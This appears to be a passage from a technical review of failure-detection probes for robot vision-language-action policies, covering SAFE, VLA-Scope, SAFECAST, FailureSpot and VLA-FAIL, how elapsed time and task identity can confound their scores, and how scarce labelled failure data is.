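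In SimplerEnv, a rollout continues to the time limit even after the robot succeeds, so the last images of a success show the finished task, such as an eggplant lying in the basket. A probe can lower its output once it detects a finished task, which separates successes and failures well by the end of the rollout but gives no warning before a failure.

### Counting the steps

Successful rollouts end early in LIBERO. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), successful rollouts on the LIBERO-Spatial suite take a median of 13 policy calls, while failures run to the time limit and take 28.

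Now suppose a probe with a summed score, like SAFE-MLP, outputs 0.5 at every call whatever the robot does. After $T$ calls its score is

$$s_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} 0.5 = 0.5\,T,$$

which is 6.5 for a typical success and 14 for a typical failure. With a threshold of 10, the alarm goes off at call 21. If every success has finished by then, the probe catches every failure without a single false alarm, and its ROC-AUC is 100%. Yet its outputs contain no information about the robot. This isn't far-fetched: in the same experiments, the number of calls alone separates failures from successes perfectly.

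Scores that aren't running totals can also depend on elapsed time. An LSTM can learn to count timesteps, and a single hidden state may contain information about how long the robot has been working. SAFE's trajectory-level labels make this more likely.

Comparing rollouts after the same number of steps avoids this problem. When *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* limits its detectors to the first five calls, which every rollout reaches, their ROC-AUC ranges from 44% to 63%. Those detectors include methods that perturb the images or the activations, so the result is not direct evidence about trained probes. The result is also inconclusive, as the paper stresses, because only 14 of the 500 rollouts failed, too few to distinguish a useful detector from guessing.

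Gu and colleagues apply this remedy when they cut all rollouts of a LIBERO task to the length of the shortest one. Within a task, a step counter then gets 50%. The correction has some limits, however:

- The cut length differs between tasks. A constant output of 0.5 adds up to 10 on a task cut at 20 calls and to 15 on a task cut at 30. If the longer task also fails more often, the counter still does better than guessing in the pooled figure, because the score now identifies the task.
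- The cut applies to the ROC-AUC comparison. The analysis of alarm times seems to use whole rollouts, because it includes failures that the annotators dated to the time limit. On LIBERO, elapsed time could have helped the probe there.
- One quick success sets the cut for its whole task. If the fastest success takes less than half the time limit, many failures begin after the cut. For those failures the ROC-AUC measures a forecast, and the difficulty of the task or scene may be the best available basis for it.

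Removing elapsed time can make task identity more important, so a study must control for both at once. Gu and colleagues come closest to doing this on the real arm, where all rollouts of a task have the same length and the outcomes are balanced. A step counter scores 50% on these rollouts, even though the time limits vary from 200 to 500 steps between tasks.

Longer elapsed time can also indicate success. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports that in simulation, 64 to 66% of the frames in OpenVLA's failed rollouts come after the failure onset. On its physical robot the figure is only 9 to 14%, or about two seconds, because the operator stops an attempt that is going wrong. Failed rollouts may therefore be shorter than successful ones, and a probe that had learned in simulation to associate long rollouts with failure would make errors on such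 a robot.

Podolinsky and colleagues count only alarms raised before the onset of failure, which limits but doesn't eliminate what a clock can gain. On LIBERO-X, failures in which the robot gets stuck begin after 15.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10.7 seconds, so some begin very late. A clock can raise its alarm in time for these late failures, and its false alarms depend on how many successful runs are still in progress at that point.

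### VLA-Scope: predicting failure in altered scenes

A change of scene often causes failure, but not always. Zhu and colleagues built VLA-Scope to predict which rollouts fail after such a change. They ran OpenVLA on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Spatial with seven kinds of change: the background, the camera, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, noise in the image, the layout of the objects, and the robot's starting position. They ran 20 rollouts for each combination of task and change, or 1,400 in total, and 649 failed. The failure rate ranged from 27.5% for a changed layout to 77.5% for a changed camera.

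VLA-Scope works in two stages. Before the robot moves, one classifier predicts from the first image and the instruction whether the scene is unusual, and another predicts the kind of change. The first classifier has a ROC-AUC of 95%, and the second is right 91% of the time. The logistic regression described earlier then computes a failure score at every step from step 10 onwards, with the predicted kind of change as one of its inputs.

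The evaluation deals with both elapsed time and known tasks. Zhu and colleagues hold out one task at a time, train on the other nine, and then pool the scores from all ten held-out tasks. They compare rollouts at fixed steps, and no rollout ends before step 60:

| Step | Successes still running | ROC-AUC | Failures scoring above 0.5 | Successes scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 751 | 68.5% | 60% | 36% |
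| 30 | 751 | 76.8% | 58% | 14% |
| 60 | 751 | 85.0% | 71% | 13% |
| 90 | 598 | 91.1% | 80% | 12% |
| 120 | 226 | 92.4% | 86% | 16% |
| 160 | 25 | 84.0% | 93% | 52% |
| 200 | 7 | 87.6% | 96% | 57% |

The 85.0% at step 60 is the most useful figure because all 1,400 rollouts are still running at that point, so their length doesn't reveal which ones will fail. Later rows leave out the quick successes, so the probe must distinguish failures from a shrinking group of slow successes.

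Zhu and colleagues also report results by the share of the rollout completed, with a ROC-AUC of 83% after the first quarter and 98% at the end. These figures do not control for elapsed time. A failure lasts 220 steps, so its first quarter ends at step 55. The median success lasts between 90 and 120 steps, so its first quarter ends between steps 22 and 30. Anything that changes with the number of steps can therefore help separate failures from successes. The same concern would apply to the first-quarter results in *ActProbe* (2026), if it defines quarters by each rollout's length. The paper also reports ROC-AUC at given time steps, which avoids the problem.

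#### How much comes from the kind of change

Removing inputs from VLA-Scope gives an idea of what its score depends on. Zhu and colleagues also retrained SAFE and ActProbe on the same rollouts. At step 60 the results were:

| Detector | Input | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Scope | kind of change, actions, hidden states | 85.0% |
| VLA-Scope without actions | kind of change, hidden states | 83.4% |
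| ActProbe | actions, instruction, step number | 81.3% |
| SAFE-MLP | hidden states | 80.6% |
| VLA-Scope without hidden states | kind of change, actions | 79.1% |
| Actions only | actions | 77.6% |
| SAFE-LSTM | hidden states | 74.1% |
| Kind of change only | kind of change | 67.4% |

Predicting failure from the kind of scene change alone gives a ROC-AUC of 67.4%. The kind of change is fixed before the robot moves, so this prediction uses no information about what the robot does. A baseline like this one is therefore a better comparison than 50% for a ROC-AUC measured on altered scenes.

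At step 10 the full VLA-Scope gets 68.5%, barely more than using the kind of change alone. By step 60 it has gained 16.5 points on the same rollouts. The task and the difficulty of the scene stay the same between those steps, so most of the gain probably comes from what happens as the robot works. Some of it could still come from difficulty, because a running average over 51 hidden states may represent the scene more precisely than the one hidden state at step 10.

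Adding hidden states to the actions and the kind of change raises the ROC-AUC by 5.9 points. If the rollouts were independent, each ROC-AUC would have a standard error of about one point, so the gain is more than noise. But hidden states describe the scene in much more detail than the seven kinds of change do. For example, they might show how far the camera has moved, which would improve the estimate of difficulty without detecting any mistake.

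Comparing rollouts within one task and one kind of change would reduce this problem. Zhu and colleagues have 70 such groups of 20 rollouts, each containing both successes and failures, and they compare two features of the actions. The median step-to-step change in the hand's commanded movement is higher among failures in 58 of the 70 groups, far more than the 35 expected by chance. Jerky movement is thus a sign of failure even when the task and the kind of change are the same. Rapid switching of the gripper is weaker evidence, since it is higher among failures in 31 groups, lower in 10 and tied in 29. The same test on the hidden states would be more informative here.

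The comparison with SAFE is an independent check of that method. SAFE-MLP reaches 80.6% on held-out tasks at a fixed step, so its performance in LIBERO doesn't depend entirely on rollout length. However, it does no better than ActProbe, which uses no hidden states. VLA-Scope's lead over both is less certain than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues used the held-out tasks to compare several ways of averaging the hidden states, which may have favored the version they chose.

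#### What happens when the probe is given the instruction

Zhu and colleagues tested task information directly by adding an embedding of the instruction, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, to a logistic regression on the actions. The ROC-AUC fell from 77.5% to 65.7%. When they instead added the predicted kind of change, it rose to 79.0%.

The fall makes sense if the probe uses the instruction to recognise the task. In a logistic regression, the embedding adds an offset to the score that stays the same throughout a rollout:

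$$\ell_t = b + w_a^{\top} a_t + w_z^{\top} z,$$

where $a_t$ stands for the action features and $z$ for the instruction. With 1,024 weights and nine training tasks, the regression can easily give each task an offset that matches its failure rate. For the tenth task, the same weights produce an offset that may have nothing to do with how hard the task is. Most rollouts of that task share one instruction, so the offset moves all their scores up or down together and spoils the comparison with other tasks.

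Pooling is only part of the explanation. On eight of the ten tasks, the version given the kind of change also ranks rollouts within the task better than the version given the instruction, so the instruction embedding seems to have distorted the weights on the actions too. The instruction is not always harmful, since ActProbe receives the same embedding and reaches 81.3%. The harm depends on how the model uses the instruction, and a test on familiar tasks could easily have missed it.

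#### Half of the successes raise an alarm

A threshold of 0.5 applied only at step 60 gives false alarms in 13% of the successes. A real monitor, however, goes off the first time the score crosses the threshold. By step 60, the score has exceeded 0.5 at least once in 542 of the 649 failures (84%) and in 381 of the 751 successes, a false-positive rate of 51%.

Most of those false alarms come from the first score, at step 10, when 36% of the successes (about 271) are already above the threshold. That score reflects little more than the kind of change, so the monitor raises false alarms in unusual scenes. Starting later or setting a higher threshold for the early steps should remove many of these alarms, but would also delay the warnings for real failures.

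VLA-Scope gives no failure score when its first classifier labels the scene normal. This excludes 216 of the altered rollouts, including 45 that fail. The method would also miss ordinary failures in unaltered scenes.

### SAFECAST: training on altered scenes

A probe may learn to treat a particular alteration as a sign of failure, as the drop from blocked images to camera jitter in Mahato and Ren's experiment suggests. *SAFECAST*, by Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, trains and calibrates SAFE on altered scenes as well, to make it more robust. These scenes form a contrast set, a term from language research for a set of small, deliberate changes to known examples.

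In simulation, Rajaprakash and colleagues modify LIBERO-Spatial by adding distractor objects that don't affect the task and having ChatGPT rewrite each instruction in three ways without changing the goal. For example, "Pick up the black bowl from the table center" becomes "lift the black bowl located at the table center". They then run the policy again in the altered scene, because the robot may act differently and reach a different outcome. To avoid near-copies in the training data, they reject a new rollout if the path of the robot's hand is too similar to those already accepted for the same task and outcome.

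The experiments compare four versions of SAFE: one without altered rollouts, one with them in training only, one with them in calibration only, and one with them in both. The simulated test uses 2,406 rollouts from LIBERO-Plus, a suite with many kinds of altered scene, where π0 succeeds 64% of the time and OpenVLA 29%. The real-world test uses a Franka arm with new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

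One of their measures is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) and recall $R$ (the share of failures that raise an alarm):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The other is an area under the curve of true against false positives, but it isn't the usual ROC-AUC. Each value of $\alpha$ gives one threshold and so one point on the curve, and the area includes only the stretch between those points. An alarm that always goes off therefore gets 0 instead of 50%. These are the results in percent, averaged over the values of $\alpha$, with F1 before the slash and the area after it:

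| Version | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raise an alarm | 52.7 / 0 | 83.1 / 0 | 73.2 / 0 | 76.5 / 0 |
| SAFE | 71.3 / 32.7 | 85.9 / 59.4 | 40.9 / 26.3 | 74.8 / 55.0 |
| Altered rollouts in training | 75.2 / 42.8 | 86.9 / 65.1 | 58.4 / 26.5 | 81.1 / 66.2 |
| Altered rollouts in calibration | 73.7 / 43.8 | 86.3 / 67.8 | 44.8 / 34.2 | 75.3 / 65.8 |
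| Altered rollouts in both (SAFECAST) | 75.3 / 44.7 | 87.3 / 80.1 | 54.1 / 38.1 | 80.5 / 66.6 |

SAFECAST beats SAFE in every column on both measures. With OpenVLA in simulation, its F1 is 4 points higher than that of an alarm that always goes off (first row). With π0 on the real arm, its F1 is 19 points lower than the constant alarm's, and it stays lower at every value of $\alpha$ the paper lists. A constant alarm gets a high F1 when most rollouts fail, so its higher score doesn't make it useful. Still, a probe with an F1 of 54% misses many failures when more than half the rollouts fail.

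The area is harder to interpret because it grows when the thresholds cover a wider range of false-positive rates. A detector that guesses at random has equal true- and false-positive rates, so its area is $0.6^2/2 = 18\%$ if its thresholds cover false-positive rates from 0 to 60%, and $0.9^2/2 = 41\%$ if they cover 0 to 90%. Adding altered rollouts to the calibration set changes only the thresholds, not the probe's scores, yet it raises the area for π0 in simulation from 33% to 44%. The version with these added rollouts is also the only one whose gain in area is statistically significant in all four settings. The largest gain in the table, 21 points for OpenVLA, is not significant after correction for multiple tests. The tests compare 30 random seeds, so they don't measure how the results would vary with new rollouts.

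More telling is the false-positive rate, which one can estimate for π0 in simulation. The paper reports that its probes catch essentially every failure there, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With a recall of 100% and a failure rate $f$, the definition of F1 gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{2f\,(1-F_1)}{(1-f)\,F_1}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, SAFE has an F1 of 80.7% and SAFECAST has 89.5%. With $f = 0.357$, the false-positive rates come to about 27% for SAFE and 13% for SAFECAST. Calibration and training on altered scenes would thus have roughly halved the false alarms and brought them close to the 10% target. This helps in the situation SAFECAST was made for, though Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore a formal guarantee.

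But a recall of 100% at every threshold is suspicious. We would expect this if the score kept rising with time, because a failed rollout that runs to the limit would eventually cross any threshold. The paper's description of its metrics, unlike SAFE's, doesn't mention cutting rollouts to equal length. If its simulated successes end early, as they normally do in LIBERO, elapsed time could account for much of the detection. Repeating the comparison at a fixed step would show whether it does.

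The altered rollouts can also introduce a shortcut, because they fail more often than the original ones. In OpenVLA's training data, 81 of 450 original rollouts fail, compared with 112 of 256 altered ones. For π0, 16 of 452 original rollouts and 15 of 87 altered ones fail. A probe that only recognised whether a scene had been altered would get a ROC-AUC of about 65% on OpenVLA's training rollouts and 67% on π0's. Predicting failure from the kind of change alone gives a similar ROC-AUC in VLA-Scope, 67.4%. Choosing altered rollouts so that they fail as often as the originals would remove this shortcut.

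Rajaprakash and colleagues also added three kinds of lighting, three table surfaces, instructions in the passive voice and instructions with a negation ("do not place it anywhere except on the plate"). Pooling these generally worked less well than using only distractors and paraphrases. The main exception was the area for π0, which is the less reliable measure. More varied scenes might be expected to help a probe that was learning a general sign of failure, but the researchers kept the number of training updates fixed, so the larger sets may have needed longer training.

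A probe trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real rollouts reached an F1 of 52% on the real arm, compared with 48% for one trained and calibrated on real rollouts. This result is more encouraging, because a probe that relied entirely on task identity and the look of the scene should do badly when both change between the simulator and the laboratory. But the gain is small, and both F1 scores are far below that of an alarm that always fires in the same setting.

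### Checks that would settle the matter

A few inexpensive checks would show how much of a probe's performance comes from shortcuts. Most of them need only the scores and outcomes that researchers already have:

- Compute the ROC-AUC within each task and then average, weighting each task by its number of failure–success pairs. Where the scene varies, the groups should share both the task and the kind of change, as in Zhu and colleagues' 70 groups.
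- Test on tasks that the probe did not train on, and keep those tasks out of the choice of settings as well. This doesn't replace the check within tasks, because pooling several held-out tasks still allows differences between them to affect the result.
- Compare rollouts at the same number of steps while all of them are still running. A fixed percentage of each rollout's own length won't do.
- Train a baseline that receives only the task and the time, and report how far the probe exceeds it.

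The last check is the least common, although the baseline needs no neural network. For task $k$ at step $t$, it is the share of training rollouts still running that went on to fail:

$$b_k(t) = \frac{F_k(t)}{F_k(t)+S_k(t)},$$

where $F_k(t)$ and $S_k(t)$ are the numbers of eventual failures and successes still running at step $t$. Ignoring the task, the counts from VLA-Scope give 46% up to step 60, 52% at step 90, 74% at step 120 and 96% at step 160. An operator with a stopwatch would know at step 160 that the rollout was almost certainly lost. A probe that outputs 0.96 at that point adds nothing, while one that outputs 0.9 at step 30 and is usually right adds a lot. For an unseen task, the baseline can use the average over the training tasks or a prediction from the instruction.

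Existing results meet these conditions only in part:

| Result | Held-out tasks | Length controlled | Task controlled | Baseline without robot behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, LIBERO-10 | yes | within each task | no | no |
| SAFE, SimplerEnv | yes | yes | yes, on unseen tasks | no |
| SAFE, real arm | yes | within each task | by balanced outcomes | 50% by design |
| VLA-Scope, step 60 | yes | yes | for two action features | kind of change, 67.4% |
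| SAFECAST, simulation | no, altered scenes instead | none described | no | constant alarm |

Anyone could compute the missing figures from SAFE's public code and rollouts. For the real arm, they would show whether SAFE-MLP's 64% on unseen tasks reflects weak detection within each task or scores that aren't comparable between tasks. If the scores aren't comparable, a few successful rollouts of the new task would be enough to set a separate threshold for it, but no threshold can make up for weak detection.

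## How much labelled failure data a probe needs

Weak detection on unseen tasks might simply mean that a probe had too few failures to learn from. Most of the published probes learned from fairly small collections. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, used three of the LIBERO-10 tasks for training and the other seven for testing, the reverse of SAFE's split. The table sets their collection beside those of Gu and colleagues (SAFE), Podolinsky and colleagues (VLA-TuG) and Zhu and colleagues (VLA-Scope):

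| Study and setting | Rollouts | Failures | Tasks | Rollouts per task | Tasks held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, LIBERO-10, each of three policies | 500 | 74 to 232 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
| SAFE, SimplerEnv, two robots | 800 | 299 | 8 | 100 | 1 per robot |
| SAFE, Franka arm | 780 | 390 | 13 | 60 | 3 |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 500 | 110 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-10, GR00T | 500 | 169 | 10 | 50 | 3 |
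| VLA-TuG, LIBERO-X, GR00T | 2,180 | 1,258 | 218 | 10 | 9 to 59 |
| VLA-TuG, Kinova arm | 399 | 254 | 8 | 50 | 1 |
| VLA-Scope, altered LIBERO-Spatial | 1,400 | 649 | 10 | 140 | 1 |
| FailureSpot, LIBERO-10, each of three policies | 500 | 93 to 231 | 10 | 50 | 7 |

Each paper trains its probe on only part of the rollouts it collects. With π0 on LIBERO-10, SAFE trains on 210 rollouts, of which about 31 are failures if the tasks fail equally often. FailureSpot trains on 90, with about 17 failures. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG trains on roughly 600 to 780 failures, depending on the split.

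### More attempts, more tasks or more detailed labels

A team with limited time can run more attempts at each task, add tasks, or mark when each failure began. These probably help in different ways.

A probe seems to need few rollouts per task if it trains on many tasks. VLA-TuG trains on six or seven rollouts of each LIBERO-X task, yet its early-detection area on seen tasks is 68%, close to the 70% it reaches with GR00T on LIBERO-10 from about 32 rollouts per task. The probe must be learning something that similar tasks share.

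There is little evidence for the natural expectation that more training tasks help most on unseen tasks. With GR00T, VLA-TuG scores 47% on unseen LIBERO-10 tasks after training on seven tasks, and 40% on new LIBERO-X tasks after training on 175. Training on 25 times as many tasks and five times as many rollouts was not enough to close the gap between seen and unseen tasks, though the extra tasks may still have helped, since LIBERO-X may well be harder.

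Ma and colleagues' retraining of SAFE points the other way. Their version had three training tasks instead of seven, with 30 training rollouts per task in both cases. SAFE-MLP's ROC-AUC on unseen tasks was lower for all three policies:

| Policy | Seven training tasks (Gu and colleagues) | Three training tasks (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| π0-FAST | 80.4% | 69.5% |
| OpenVLA | 73.5% | 54.5% |

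SAFE-LSTM lost 11 points on average. The missing tasks may not explain the whole drop, because Ma and colleagues also generated their own rollouts and tested on different tasks. On seen tasks, where the number of other tasks should matter less, SAFE-MLP fell by 22 points with π0-FAST and rose by 5 with π0, so something besides the number of tasks must have changed.

Neither the SAFE paper nor the VLA-TuG paper gives a curve of accuracy against training-set size, which would be better evidence. Ma and colleagues vary the amount of data, but always with the same three tasks. A useful experiment would hold the total at, say, 300 rollouts and compare 10 tasks of 30 rollouts each with 30 tasks of 10 each. LIBERO-X has enough tasks for the 30-task condition.

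Probes can be trained without labels of when failure began. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek use none, FailureSpot uses them for some failed training rollouts, and VLA-TuG uses one for every failed training rollout.

### Failures get scarcer as policies improve

If a policy fails in a fraction $f$ of its attempts, collecting $F$ failures takes about

$$N = \frac{F}{f}$$

rollouts. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time needs about 1,000 rollouts for 100 failures, and one that succeeds 99% of the time needs 10,000. In simulation this is mostly a matter of computing time. On a real arm, at two minutes per attempt including the reset, 1,000 attempts take 33 hours.

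Collecting failures takes more attempts if every task has to supply its own. Gu and colleagues collected 30 failures for each of their 13 real tasks, which would have taken about 3,900 attempts with a policy that succeeded 90% of the time. The policy succeeds 98% of the time on the Coke can task, which they dropped from SimplerEnv, so collecting 30 failures on that task alone would have taken 1,500 attempts.

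Rare types of failure are even harder to collect. Failing to press a button accounts for about 2% of GR00T's failures on LIBERO-10, or three rollouts. If a policy failed in 10% of its attempts and 2% of those failures were of this type, collecting 20 examples would take 10,000 rollouts. Adding successful rollouts helps set the threshold but can't make up for the shortage of failures.

### Whether induced failures resemble natural ones

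Researchers make up for the shortage of failures by making the task harder. Podolinsky and colleagues obstructed the scene camera in half of their LIBERO-10 rollouts, and Zhu and colleagues altered every scene. But a probe trained on these rollouts may learn the kinds of failure that the alteration causes, or simply recognise the alteration.

The mix of failures certainly varies between collections. Podolinsky and colleagues sorted GR00T's failures by type, and the shares of three types were:

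| Type of failure | LIBERO-10, half with obstructed view | LIBERO-X | Kinova arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the wrong object | 2% | 37% | 1% |
| Fails to grasp the object | 13% | 9% | 57% |
| Stuck or making no progress | 30% | 14% | 12% |

A probe trained on LIBERO-X would have many examples of a robot reaching confidently for the wrong object, which almost never happened on the real arm. It would have comparatively few failed grasps, which made up most of the real failures. Some of this difference must come from the tasks and the robots, so the table isn't enough to tell whether obstructing a camera produces unnatural failures.

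The LIBERO-10 data could settle the question, at least for that alteration. Researchers could train a probe on failures with the obstructed view and test it on failures of the same tasks with a clear view. Podolinsky and colleagues instead report combined results for both halves.

*FailBench* (2026) tests vision-language models that judge from a recording whether a robot succeeded. It points out that when failures are constructed, a model can partly rely on recognising how the data were made. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest, and all five that could be compared with their own base model did worse than it. These models judge videos, so the result doesn't carry over directly to probes on hidden states. But it is what one would expect if detectors trained on one source of failures learned features specific to that source.

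Collecting failures from ordinary use avoids the problem. A robot fleet that makes 200 attempts a day and fails in 5% of them produces 100 usable failures in ten days if someone stores the hidden states and records the outcomes.

### FailureSpot: pseudo-labels first, then a few human labels

Ma and colleagues assume that marking failure onsets is laborious. They first train a probe on the VLA's hidden states, using rough labels computed from the robot's actions, then ask people to mark only the rollouts about which the probe is most uncertain.

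The rough labels, or pseudo-labels, combine three signals. One measures how much the VLA has changed its plan. If the VLA outputs $H$ actions and the robot executes the first $K$, the signal is the average distance between the next few actions of the old plan and the corresponding actions of the new one:

$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\| a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{\,j} \big\|, \qquad M = \min(K, H-K).$$

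OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, so for that model the signal is the distance between consecutive actions. The other two signals are the average size of all the actions in the chunk, $r_t$, and the average size of the actions the robot will execute, $r_t^{\text{exec}}$. Very small actions suggest the robot is frozen, and very large ones suggest it is moving erratically.

Ma and colleagues add to each signal $u$ a running average, $E_t(u) = 0.8\,E_{t-1}(u) + 0.2\,u_t$, so that a lasting change counts for more than a brief one. They then take a weighted sum,

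$$s_t = [c_t + E_t(c)] + \eta_1[r_t + E_t(r)] + \eta_2[r_t^{\text{exec}} + E_t(r^{\text{exec}})],$$

and rescale it so that nearly all training steps lie between 0 and 1. If the 1st percentile of $s_t$ is 1 and the 99th is 5, a step with $s_t = 4$ gets a pseudo-label of 0.75.

No choice of weights lets this sum mark both very small and very large actions as failures. With positive weights, the sum is high when the robot moves a lot and changes its plans, and low when the robot is frozen, so frozen robots are labelled normal. Negative weights on the action sizes would make frozen robots easier to detect but large erratic motions harder to detect.

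#### Choosing what to label

The probe trained on pseudo-labels gives each step a failure probability $p$. Its uncertainty at that step is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

which is 0.69 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.33 at $p = 0.9$. Ma and colleagues average this over each rollout and send the most uncertain rollouts to a person. This is a form of active learning, in which the model's own uncertainty determines which examples people label.

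The person marks the first clear deviation from the task. If the robot recovers and succeeds, the person also marks the recovery, and the steps in between count as failing. Most other probes are trained with every step of a successful rollout labelled as normal, so FailureSpot, unlike them, can learn from mistakes that the robot corrects.

The budget is 15%, which the paper describes in one place as a share of all seen-task rollouts and in another as a share of the training rollouts. Either way, it is only 14 to 23 rollouts per policy.

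#### Results by share labelled

These are the ROC-AUC values in percent on unseen tasks for probes that use an MLP. The figure before the slash ranks whole rollouts, and the figure after it ranks single time steps by whether the robot is failing at that moment:

| Training | Rollouts with onset labels | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP (outcomes only) | none | 67.7 / 76.6 | 69.5 / 81.9 | 54.5 / 64.7 |
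| Pseudo-labels only | none | 30.4 / 30.7 | 73.7 / 73.3 | 38.2 / 61.3 |
| Onset labels only | 15%, not selected | 58.6 / 61.8 | 79.5 / 78.6 | 41.1 / 38.0 |
| Pseudo-labels, then onset labels | 15%, random | 75.1 / 78.3 | 71.7 / 73.3 | 47.9 / 63.9 |
| Outcomes, then onset labels | 15%, most uncertain | 73.0 / 80.1 | 83.0 / 80.3 | 55.5 / 58.2 |
| FailureSpot (pseudo-labels, then onset labels) | 15%, most uncertain | 81.8 / 90.5 | 82.6 / 85.8 | 50.3 / 63.0 |

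With π0, about 20 labelled rollouts let FailureSpot beat SAFE-MLP by 14 points on both rollouts and time steps. Choosing uncertain rollouts instead of random ones accounts for 12 points on time steps. With π0-FAST, the gain over SAFE-MLP is 13 points on rollouts and 4 on time steps. With OpenVLA, there is no gain on unseen tasks, and SAFE-LSTM scores 67.7% on time steps, higher than both versions of FailureSpot.

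The pseudo-labels on their own work only for π0-FAST, which tends to fail with large swinging motions. OpenVLA often freezes, and π0 often repeats the same failed grasp with very similar plans. For π0 the pseudo-labels are worse than guessing, as expected from the weighted sum. They may still be a useful start, because reversing the sign of a score with a ROC-AUC of 31% would raise it to 69%, and training the probe on a few correct labels could reverse the sign.

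Ma and colleagues also varied the share of rollouts used for pseudo-label training from 20 to 80% and the share with human labels from 0 to 20%. Increasing either share helped, but adding human labels helped much more.

I would not put much weight on the exact numbers, which are averages over three seeds with no standard deviations.

Elapsed time may also raise the scores on time steps, because failing steps come late in a rollout. SAFE-MLP's running total scores 9 to 12 points higher on time steps than on whole rollouts. A baseline that used only the step number would show how much of FailureSpot's 90% could be achieved from elapsed time alone.

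#### A weaker showing in another team's hands

Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt FailureSpot and measured its early-detection area, where guessing scores about 20%. On unseen tasks it scored 36% with π0.5 and 45% with GR00T on LIBERO-10, but only 20 to 26% in the three LIBERO-X tests. SAFE-MLP scored 24 to 46% in those three tests.

A shortage of labels probably isn't the reason, since 15% of the LIBERO-X training rollouts is at least 150. The measure is a more likely reason, because FailureSpot trains its score to stay low until the mistake, while the early-detection area counts only alarms at or before it. Podolinsky and colleagues' own network also did worst in these tests under the post-onset rule, which has a similar effect. The pseudo-labels may also suit LIBERO-X badly, because a robot can move smoothly and consistently towards the wrong object. The results suggest that FailureSpot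 is better at recognising a failure in progress than at warning of one, but they don't refute the original results, because the rebuilt version used different policies and hidden states.

### Labels are cheap, failures are not

Gemini's annotations cost Podolinsky and colleagues about a cent per failed rollout and less than $50 in all, including annotations they never used. At that price, labelling when every failure in FailureSpot's training set occurs would cost less than a dollar per policy. This weakens the case for labelling only a few rollouts, unless human labels are much more accurate. If they are, it still makes sense to have people label only the uncertain rollouts.

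Collecting 100 failures from a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would take 33 hours of robot time, while marking when each failure occurred would cost about a dollar. Labelled failure data is therefore scarce mainly because failures are slow to collect.

Gemini's task here was easier than in ordinary use, because the rollouts were already known to have failed and it only had to identify when each failure happened and classify it. Deciding whether a rollout failed at all can be harder. In *FailBench*, the best of 13 models reached an average balanced accuracy of 77%, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on physical contact. If a team used a video model to decide the outcomes of its stored rollouts, many of the probe's training labels would be wrong, so a person should probably check at least the outcomes.

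### Detectors that need no failures

Another response to the shortage is to train detectors without failure data. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) took this approach and compared several detectors on single-task policies. According to Gu and colleagues, the two best, LogpZO and RND, each train a network on successful rollouts and give a high score to anything unfamiliar.

The most direct test of success-only training against a trained probe is still Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, in which the novelty detector LogpZO fell to 63% on unseen tasks while SAFE-MLP kept 90%. When Gu and colleagues also trained LogpZO on failures, it averaged 71% on unseen simulated tasks, against 78% for SAFE-MLP. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, which used only three training tasks, LogpZO trained on both successes and failures matched SAFE-MLP for π0 and OpenVLA and beat it by 12 points for π0-FAST. SAFE's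 advantage may therefore depend on having enough training tasks.

The single-sample version of STAC needs no training. In the three simulated settings where it applies, it averages 74% on Gu and colleagues' unseen tasks, compared with 80% for SAFE-MLP. The two score about the same when the policy is π0-FAST, while SAFE-MLP leads by 14 points in SimplerEnv. STAC's average is respectable for a detector that needs no labelled failures for training, but on the real arm it did worse than guessing.

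#### VLA-FAIL

*VLA-FAIL*, by Seligmann and colleagues, combines both ideas. They argue that collecting failures is costly and possibly unsafe, and that a detector should also catch kinds of failure nobody has recorded.

One of its two scores, LLMD, measures how far the VLA's last-layer vectors lie from those it produces on its own fine-tuning data. Each position $s$ in the action chunk has its own mean $\mu_s$ and covariance $\Sigma_s$, and the score is the largest squared Mahalanobis distance over all positions:

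$$\text{LLMD}_t = \max_s\; (f_s - \mu_s)^{\top}\Sigma_s^{-1}(f_s - \mu_s).$$

For flow-matching policies, Seligmann and colleagues compute the vectors $f_s$ from the same initial noise every time, so that only the observation can change the score.

The other score, ACC, compares the overlapping parts of consecutive plans, as STAC does, but divides the difference by how far the hand is about to move. A difference of 2 cm counts as 0.2 if the plan covers 10 cm and as 0.5 if it covers 4 cm, because the same error matters more in a delicate movement. ACC is then smoothed, with each new value given a weight of only 10%, so a single change of plan does not raise an alarm. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

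Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller model, on six real tasks with about 80 rollouts per task. With π0.5, VLA-FAIL's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.81 on a block task, 0.68 on a drawer task and 0.63 on a cup task. The best competitor on each task scored 0.85, 0.72 and 0.61, but needed 32 samples per call. VLA-FAIL therefore performed roughly as well as detectors that are much slower. None of those competitors is a trained failure probe, so it is unknown whether VLA-FAIL would beat SAFE or VLA-TuG.

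Like other novelty detectors, LLMD is likely to have trouble with tasks outside the fine-tuning data, so VLA-FAIL seems best suited to a robot with a fixed set of tasks. It could also be the first monitor on a new robot, while the team collects the failures needed to train a probe.

### Whether a probe survives an update of the policy

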